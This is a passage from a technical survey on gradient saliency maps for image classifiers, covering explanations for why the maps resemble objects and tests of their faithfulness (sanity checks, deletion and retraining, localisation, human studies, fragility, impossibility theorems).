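Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map of one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They tested this explanation by putting the digit at the top of every image. The maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit but not the pattern.

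A smaller example shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, holds the signal, +1 or −1, which gives the class. The others are all 0. The sum x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 classifies every example correctly, and its derivative is 1 for all five values, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that among the infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer that separate the classes by the widest margin, there is one whose gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal and zero everywhere else. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds this network, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

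The leaked derivatives correctly measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not how much each pixel contributes to it. Drawing the strokes of a 0 over the square pattern could well raise the score for "0", just as adding strokes turned some handwritten twos into eights.

Adversarially trained networks did not have this problem. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image. The maps from these networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work, but the ten-value example suggests one. If every value may change by up to 0.35, lowering the first five takes their sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the class. A robust network therefore has to ignore values that small, for example by replacing each x_i in the sum with ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i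 − 0.5). This function is flat around 0, so the derivative is zero at the empty positions and only the signal appears on the map.

On photographs, Shah and colleagues kept only the pixels with the largest derivatives, blacked out the rest, and trained a new network on the resulting images. They then did the same with the smallest derivatives. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping the pixels with the smallest derivatives gave higher accuracy when fewer than 40% of the pixels remained. For robust networks, keeping those with the largest derivatives gave higher accuracy. The test measures which pixels contain class information, and the original network may not have used those pixels. The result is still direct evidence against the simple account for ordinary networks, because under that account the most informative pixels should have large derivatives.

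### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the clearer maps by the angle between the gradient and the image. Take a linear classifier with the score w·x that chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. The distance from an image to the nearest one with a different answer is

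|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. For an image of a given size, the classifier is most robust when its weights are proportional to the image, in which case the gradient map looks like the image. Etmann and colleagues call the left-hand side, with the gradient in place of w, the alignment.

With biases, the alignment and the robustness are no longer equal. In the two-pixel example, the difference between the two logits near (1, 2) is x1 + 2x2 − 3. Its gradient, (1, 2), is parallel to the image, so the alignment is 2.24. But the −3, which comes from the biases, makes the logits equal at (0.6, 1.2), which is only 0.89 from the image, so the robustness is 0.89. In a ReLU network without biases, the alignment of this logit difference equals the robustness as long as the linear approximation holds up to the point where the answer changes.

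Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the gradient of the loss. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment between saliency map and image. On handwritten digits, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. Across individual photographs within one ImageNet network, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation. More robust networks therefore tend to have maps that look more like their images, but a close resemblance on one photograph does not show that the network's answer for that photograph is hard to change.

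Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. It depends on how preprocessing shifts the pixel values, and it is highest when the map copies the whole image, including the background. Guided backpropagation can produce maps of this kind, and they can look convincing.

Srinivas and colleagues give a more specific reason for the resemblance. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and researchers often picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, in that space. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, and moving off it adds something like static. They prove that, for very small random changes, a network responds less to off-manifold changes than to changes in general exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold. A gradient along the manifold consists of changes plausible for a photograph, which is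 why it looks like part of one.

In the two-pixel network, suppose the second pixel of every realistic image is twice as bright as the first, as in (1, 2). The gradient (8, 1) is the sum of (2, 4), which points along the line of realistic images, and (6, −3), which is at right angles to it. On that line, 8x1 + x2 and 2x1 + 4x2 both equal 10x1, so a network with the gradient (2, 4) could give every nearby realistic image the same score as the original network does. The training data therefore cannot determine the (6, −3) part, which makes up 69% of the gradient's squared length. A penalty on the size of the gradient would remove this part without any loss of accuracy, leaving (2, 4), which is proportional to the image.

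Penalising the other part does have a cost, because the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues therefore predicted that stronger training for robustness would first reduce the off-manifold response and only later the on-manifold response, along with accuracy. They tested this with ResNets on CIFAR-10, using another network to estimate the manifold:

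| Training for robustness | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | higher than on-manifold | high | high | noisy |
| Intermediate | low | still high | still high | most like the object |
| Excessive | low | low | falls steeply | less like the object again |

The pattern was similar for two closely related methods, training with a gradient penalty and training with random noise. This helps explain why Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps after training on noisy images.

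To measure how much the maps looked like objects, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the density gradient of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. This comparison links robustness to the density account through an estimate independent of the classifier. But it used a measure of visual similarity, so it is better evidence that the maps look like density gradients than that their values match. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

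In their theory, a perfect classifier's gradient covers only the parts of the image that carry information about the class, which they call the signal, so the theory doesn't predict that maps will outline the whole photograph. In a dataset where wolves usually stand in snow, the snow is part of the signal. With many varied classes, almost everything in the picture may be informative, and then even a perfect classifier's map would have no clean outline.

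### Edges from the architecture

Some of the resemblance needs no learning at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* includes an analysis of a network with one convolutional layer whose outputs are added up, and finds that its gradient maps mostly show edges. A row of six pixels is enough to see why. Let the filter subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and let the score be the sum of the results after a ReLU:

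| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU is on only where the brightness rises, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the edge. More generally, the same ReLUs are on or off at neighbouring positions in an even area, so the gradient there is uniform. It changes where the picture changes. An object usually has a clear edge, so its outline appears on the map, along with the outlines of everything else in the picture.

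### Gradients and the first layer's weights

The backward pass ends at the first layer, so every input gradient is a weighted sum of that layer's weight vectors. If the first layer of a fully connected network gives a pixel only small weights, the pixel will be dark on almost any map. Which pixels are bright therefore depends partly on the weights the first layer learns.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for this, called the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution):

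WᵀW ∝ average over the training data of ∇S · ∇Sᵀ

The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. For the gradient (8, 1), the outer product is a two-by-two matrix with 64 and 1 on the diagonal and 8 elsewhere. The diagonal of the average contains each pixel's mean squared derivative over the training data. The diagonal of WᵀW contains the sum of each pixel's squared weights into the first layer, which is 5 and 2 in the two-pixel network. According to the ansatz, training makes these two matrices proportional, so the pixels that affect the output most also get the largest weights. Later versions raise the average to a power.

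In four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two sides was at least 0.97. For a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, the average highlighted the eyes, which exposed a flaw in the network. Giving every face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.22. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the formula to filters by averaging over patches of the image, and includes a proof for a single training step from filters that start at zero.

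Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for linear networks with L layers under idealised training, with the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. They also found a simple ReLU network for which it fails. That network's score is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and its first-layer weights W give a WᵀW equal to the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, both ReLUs are on for a quarter of them, so the average gradient outer product has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. The ansatz requires some positive power of that matrix to be proportional to the identity, but none is.

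Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that holds exactly once training with weight decay has settled. For the first layer, its diagonal gives

(WᵀW)_ii = −(1/λ) · average over the training data of x_i · ∂ℓ/∂x_i

where ℓ is the loss and λ the strength of the weight decay. This is gradient times input, applied to the loss and averaged over the training set. On a dataset designed to separate the two formulas, the new one matched the trained weights with a cosine similarity of 0.994, while the average gradient outer product stayed below 0.068. On ordinary image data both correlated with the weights, the new formula generally more strongly.

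*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) turns the average into a saliency method, but wrongly describes the ansatz as proved. One version of the method uses each pixel's mean squared derivative as the map for every image. Another multiplies the size of the ordinary gradient by the square root of that mean, scaled to at most 1. The tests used 8-by-8 images containing a four-pixel shape, and computer-generated scenes of solid objects. The scores measure how well the map's bright area overlaps the shape or objects, and higher is better.

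| Task | Random map | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Average only | Gradient times average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, added to the background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.235 | 0.314 |
| Fixed shape, multiplied with the background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.337 | 0.204 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Computer-generated scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.149 | 0.129 |

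The average works when the evidence is always in the same place, but nearly fails when the evidence moves, because the average then spreads over every possible position. Katakam counts the scenes as a success for the combined method because it beat integrated gradients by 18%, but a random map did slightly better than both. SmoothGrad had the best overlap on the scenes, at 0.179.

### Which explanations are compatible

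Feature leakage fits the manifold account well. No BlockMNIST image has a faint digit drawn over the square pattern, so adding one moves the image off the manifold, where the training data do not determine how the network should respond. Robust networks learn not to respond to the faint digit, although ordinary networks do.

The square pattern is full of edges but stays dark in the maps when the digit is always at the top, so the edges that the architecture produces cannot fully explain the resemblance. The ansatz accounts for this in the fully connected network, whose first layer can learn to ignore the bottom block, but not in the ResNet, which applies the same filters to both blocks. In the ResNet, the difference must therefore arise in later layers.

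The density account is compatible with the manifold account if one differentiates class probabilities rather than logits. For a perfect classifier, the gradient of a class probability is a weighted difference between the density gradients of the classes, and any function added to all the logits cancels out. The probability gradient can therefore have the structure of real photographs even if the logits model the densities poorly. A logit gradient may also contain features common to several classes, as Wang and Wang's logit map of the albatross did.

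Of the proposed explanations, the size of the gradient has the best experimental support. Srinivas and Fleuret, Etmann and colleagues, and Srinivas and colleagues each trained networks with a penalty on the gradient's size, and each found that the maps came to look more like the images. Ordinary training has no such explicit penalty, so it is less certain why its maps resemble objects as much as they do.

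## Whether the maps are faithful to the model

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable cat from a network with random weights, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Researchers also can't compare a map with the right answer, because nobody knows which pixels a trained network uses. They instead test for properties that a faithful map should have. For example, the map should change when the network changes, and removing the pixels it marks should affect the network's output. Each test relies on an extra assumption, and most disputes are about those assumptions.

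### Resetting the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two tests. The first replaces the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the logits and working down to the first layer, and compares the map with the original at every stage. If the map stays the same, it can't help debug the network, because a network that has learned nothing gets the same map. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

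The researchers judged similarity by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation compares the pixels' rankings by attribution in the two maps, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the patterns in small patches of the two maps.

| Method | Weights reset from the top | Labels shuffled |
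|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | map changes a lot |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | outline of the object stays, signed rank correlation falls to about zero | signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the first test. The maps that changed least looked most like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a neural network.

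A map of absolute values can look much the same even when the gradient changes sign. If the output weights in the two-pixel network change from 3 and −2 to −2 and 3, the gradient at (1, 2) changes from (8, 1) to (−7, 1). Brightening the first pixel now lowers the score, but that pixel is still much brighter than the second in the map.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by the image, which puts the image's own structure into the map and adds to this effect. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, point out that two unrelated random vectors look alike once they are multiplied by the same image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this by leaving the multiplication out of integrated gradients. In an Inception network, the maps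 then looked random from the third reset layer on, and their structural similarity to the original was little more than half that of the multiplied maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at a map both with and without the multiplier.

On Inception v3, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same rank correlation with their original maps when the signs were kept. The plain gradient's advantage in this test therefore depends on how the maps look and on measures that ignore the sign.

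### What counts as a change

The choice of similarity measure affects the verdict. Binder and colleagues, who objected that noisy maps pass easily, traced this to the formula for structural similarity. One factor in it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.04 and the usual C of 0.0009, the factor is 0.01, so the maps count as almost completely different. Smooth maps have the opposite problem. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's structural similarity stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* counts Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

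A second objection is that resetting the top layers may leave much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, because the skip connections carry information past the reset layer. A faithful map should therefore change only partly. This argument is weaker for the later stages of the test, in which no trained weights remain.

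Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps of a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from that of a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on pairs of small photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

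Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation and may be too weak to separate methods at all. Their evidence is mainly example pictures. This evidence also fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation depends little on the later layers, because training on a different task changes the early layers as well. A method can therefore respond to what a network has learned to detect without showing how the network uses it to choose a class.

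Gupta and Arora's own method shows that passing the randomization test may mean little. It computes gradient times input for every class and keeps a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive value there, or the lowest negative one. In a network with random weights, every class is equally likely to have that value, so with 1,000 classes the method removes nearly all pixels and leaves the map almost blank. The method passes because this is a large change. Removing pixels that support another class more strongly may well be sensible, but the pass results from comparing so many classes and doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

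In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions of the test. One averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise is not mistaken for sensitivity to the weights. The other measures whether a method's maps become more disordered once all the weights are random, instead of comparing two maps. Both improve the measurement, but neither can show that a map is right, since a map can change with the network and be wrong each time.

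### Deleting pixels

The deletion and insertion tests used in many of the earlier comparisons are stricter, because a map scores well only if removing or adding the pixels it ranks highest changes the class score quickly. Sensitivity-n is a related test that removes random groups of pixels.

The score may also fall because the network has never seen a photograph full of grey holes, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by setting a network's weights by hand, so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common of those colours. They also made a second version that responds unpredictably to any other colour, as a trained network might. For both versions, they ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the pixels known to be relevant, and checked whether the usual tests gave the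 same ranking.

| Test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion became useless in the second network, probably because it starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced. Even in the first network, which showed no erratic behaviour, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the truth.

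These tests are still the standard. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, measure faithfulness by insertion and deletion and report that search methods score best. A search method divides the photograph into regions, 64 in their experiments, and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most when combined with those already chosen. This takes roughly 4,000 runs of the network per image. Because such a method chooses regions by scoring masked images, it is bound to do well on a test that does the same, and it shares the test's problem with unnatural pictures. One of the two scores can also improve while the other gets worse. On photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, Gu and colleagues' improved search raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848, but it also raised the deletion score, for which lower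 is better, from 0.130 to 0.142.

### Retraining after deletion

One way to make grey holes familiar is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
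3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map found the informative pixels, a new network trained on images without them should do badly. The test needs a comparison with random removal because photographs contain so much repetition. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, a ResNet-50 could still learn to classify ImageNet photographs with about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% for intact ones.

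By this standard, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, even with ordinary SmoothGrad averaging. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did much better than random. The gap is strikingly large, given that squaring before averaging is a small change in the formula. Part of the reason is probably that removing pixels by a speckled ranking leaves many of their neighbours in place, which carry nearly the same information, while removing whole connected areas leaves less to learn from.

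That explanation also shows that ROAR measures the information left in the images. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, either one is enough to tell the classes apart, and the network uses only the first. A faithful map marks only the first pixel. A new network trained without that pixel learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map scores as badly as one that marks an irrelevant pixel. A map that marks both gets a perfect score, although it is wrong about the original network. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) makes the same general objection, that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

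The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A map that precisely outlines a rooster leaves a rooster-shaped hole, from which the new network can learn. ROAR would then give the map a lower score because of its precision.

### Networks with known evidence

A test needs no deletion if the evidence is known in advance, as it is in BlockMNIST, the dataset that exposed feature leakage. Yang and Kim made a more natural-looking dataset by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into 100,000 photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears in every kind of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Without the pasted objects, the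 object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

A pasted dog should therefore matter less to the scene network than the scenery it covers. Yang and Kim counted how often each method's maps showed this, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. In another test, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the logits almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still changed their attributions to that area noticeably in over 80% of the images, which Yang and Kim blame on the multiplication by the image.

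The second result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. A dog that leaves the logits unchanged may contain some parts that raise a score and others that lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim's maps showed only positive attributions, so a method that correctly found both kinds of part would appear to have wrongly highlighted the dog. The methods also ranked differently when Yang and Kim compared networks. The plain gradient, which was good at avoiding false alarms, differed little between the object network and the scene network, while Grad-CAM differed most among the heatmap methods.

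Zhang and colleagues argue that designing the data is not enough to establish which evidence a network uses, because the network can ignore some of it. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100% accuracy by using only the objects near the edge of the image, although the objects in the centre were equally informative. Anyone who assumed that the network used all the informative objects would have judged a faithful map wrong for leaving out the centre. They therefore set the weights by hand.

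In their colour-counting network, every pixel of a coloured patch matters equally and the background, a dark grey of (20, 20, 20), doesn't matter. They required an F1 score of at least 0.5, which combines how much of the map falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covers. Integrated gradients passed with the dark grey as its baseline and failed with black. The two colours look nearly the same on a screen, but with a black baseline every background pixel differs from the baseline and can be given credit. Occlusion had the same weakness. Grad-CAM passed when only positive evidence counted, though enlarging its coarse map blurred the edges. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

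This network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small ResNet, but its score has an odd shape because each colour detector responds only within one brightness level of its target and is flat everywhere else. Training is unlikely to produce such a function. A failure here therefore proves that a method can fail, which is all Zhang and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on ordinary classifiers.

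### Comparing maps with outlines drawn by people

Localisation tests replace the unknown truth with a region that a person has marked. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used them to find out whether larger networks have better maps. They compared 11 networks, from 7 to 303 million parameters, on chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). If the marked region contains K pixels, their main score is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that fall inside it. A random map would on average score the share of the image that the region covers, which gives a useful yardstick:

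| | COVID | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map (expected) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Plain gradient, ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradient, ResNet-101 (43 million) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradient, ViT-L/16 (303 million) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-101 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-L/16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

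Size made no consistent difference, and most scores were not far above chance. The transformer's low Grad-CAM scores may have a technical cause. Cedro and Chlebus took the derivatives after the last attention layer. Chefer and colleagues had pointed out that the patches have zero derivatives there if only the class token feeds the classifier.

On the pneumothorax images, the networks separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, but their maps barely overlapped the marked areas. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on evidence outside those areas. They also note that the marked areas are tiny, so a small misplacement reduces the score to almost nothing. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

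### Whether maps help people predict a network

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Some participants saw no maps at all, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching areas computed without the network.

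There were three tasks. In the first, the network told wolves from huskies mainly by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused two kinds of fox from ImageNet, and the participants had to anticipate its mistakes. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who saw maps divided by the accuracy of people who did not, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

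| Map | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round of the wolf task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the network's answers, while people who had seen no maps predicted 63%. This is good evidence that maps can expose a background bias. No method helped with the foxes. With about 30 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of one in the scores.

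Colin and colleagues found that scores on the deletion test did not predict usefulness. If anything, better scores went with slightly lower usefulness. Their preferred explanation for the fox task is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, their colour or the fur around them. In support, they found maps less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. This evidence comes from six methods and three tasks, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

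Usefulness also differs from faithfulness. A map can be exactly faithful to the model but too speckled for anyone to learn from in 15 examples. It can also help because of how it is presented, as a large blob on the snow probably does.

### Two images, one answer, different maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that changes to an image too small for people to see can rearrange its map while the network's answer stays the same. They found this for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* that such changes can also make the map take on an unrelated pattern chosen in advance, with the network's output nearly constant. Whoever supplies the images could therefore deceive a person who checks a classifier by its maps.

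Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each of them is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged and changes the gradient's direction only where the surface bends. They proved that, for a smooth network, the gradient turns by no more than the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it.

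In the two-pixel network, the images with a score of 15 form a line with a corner at (2, 2). The images (1.999, 2.008) and (2.001, 1.998) lie on either side of the corner and both score exactly 15, but their gradients, (8, 1) and (6, 3), point 19 degrees apart. A corner is an extreme case of curvature, and ReLU networks have a great many corners. The problem grows with the number of pixels, because tiny changes add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each of 150,528 values by 0.01 is invisible, but it moves the image by 0.01 · √150,528, or about 3.9, which is almost four times as far as changing one value from 0 to 1.

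As a remedy, they propose computing the map with SoftPlus in place of ReLU, which rounds the corners and limits the curvature in proportion to β. With β = 10, both images in the example have a gradient of about (7.0, 2.0). They proved that, for a single ReLU unit, this gives the same result as SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. Like SmoothGrad, it has the drawback of describing a smoother function than the classifier.

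### Guarantees of stability

Smoothing makes a map more stable in practice, but Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, wanted a guarantee that covers every change up to a given size. They average the map over noisy images drawn evenly from a ball around the photograph. If the photograph moves a little, the old ball and the new one overlap, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages. Only the parts outside it can make a difference. If no single map in the balls is longer than M, measured as a vector, the average map h can shift by at most

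a = M · V_U / V_S

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U the volume that belongs to only one of the two. From this they derive a lower limit for the cosine of the angle between the old map and the new one, ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²).

The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network's architecture, but the published lower limit on the cosine is slightly too high. The formula is correct for a shift at right angles to the map, but a shift that also points partly backwards turns the map further. If a is half the length of h, the cosine can fall to 0.87, while the formula gives 0.89. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. For a photograph with 150,528 values, two balls share 90% of their volume only if the distance between their centres is at most about 0.065% of the radius.

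Wang and Kong also changed images to disturb the maps and measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels stayed the same:

| How the network was trained | Gradient, plain / smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain / smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| To resist misclassification (TRADES) | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| To keep the direction of its maps stable (IGR) | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

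Training made far more difference than smoothing, which even lowered the overlap for the TRADES network. But this training, like training with a rounded ReLU, produces a different classifier.

Stability alone is no evidence that a map is faithful. A method that draws the same circle on every photograph is perfectly stable, but the circle doesn't depend on the network. When a network's gradient differs between two nearly identical images, a faithful gradient map has to differ too.

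### What complete attributions cannot settle

The tests so far cover particular methods on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They showed that attributions from every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, can be no better than random guessing for answering some simple questions about a network's behaviour.

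The construction changes the network near the image and makes up for the change elsewhere, so that the attributions stay the same. The two-pixel network needs just two more hidden units, which depend only on the first pixel:

h(x1) = 20·ReLU(x1 − 0.8) − 40·ReLU(x1 − 0.9)

The function h is 0 at a brightness of 0, rises to 2 at 0.9 and returns to 0 at 1. Relative to a black baseline, it adds nothing to the image's score, so by completeness it also adds nothing to the total credit. By linearity, the new network's attributions are the old network's plus those of h. Since h does not depend on the second pixel, that pixel gets no credit from h, and the first pixel gets none either.

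| At (1, 2) | S | S + h |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (6.5, 0.5) | (6.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value, black baseline | (5.5, 1.5) | (5.5, 1.5) |
| Gradient | (8, 1) | (−12, 1) |
| Score after brightening the first pixel by 0.01 | 7.08 | 6.88 |

A developer may want to know whether brightening the first pixel slightly would raise the score. The answer is yes for one network and no for the other, but the attributions are identical. Any rule that infers the answer from the map alone must therefore give the same result for both networks and be wrong for one. A rule that returns "yes" with some probability does so equally often for both. In the worst case, its probability of being right when the answer is yes and its probability of being right when the answer is no therefore add up to at most 1, which is what guessing achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues apply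 the result to finding features that a model uses but should not, and to advising people how to change a decision made about them.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, so ReLU networks qualify. The theorem describes the worst case in that class and doesn't establish how often training produces a network like S + h. The bump in h needs a slope of −20 over a tenth of the brightness range, so someone who knew that the network's slopes change slowly could rule it out. The theorem is therefore less informative about networks trained with a penalty on their gradients than about networks about which nothing is known.

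The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It gives the right answer in this example but fails for a slightly larger change to the input. Darkening the first pixel from 1 to 0.8 lowers the score of both networks by 1.6, but the gradient of S + h predicts a rise of 2.4.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then testing it directly by running the network on suitably changed inputs. In the example, one extra run at (1.01, 2) answers a question that no complete and linear attribution can. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a developer could edit the photographs to put the same wolves on grass and count how often the answer changes. This takes more runs than a gradient map, the edited photographs have to look natural enough for the network to process them normally, and someone has to suspect beforehand that the snow matters.
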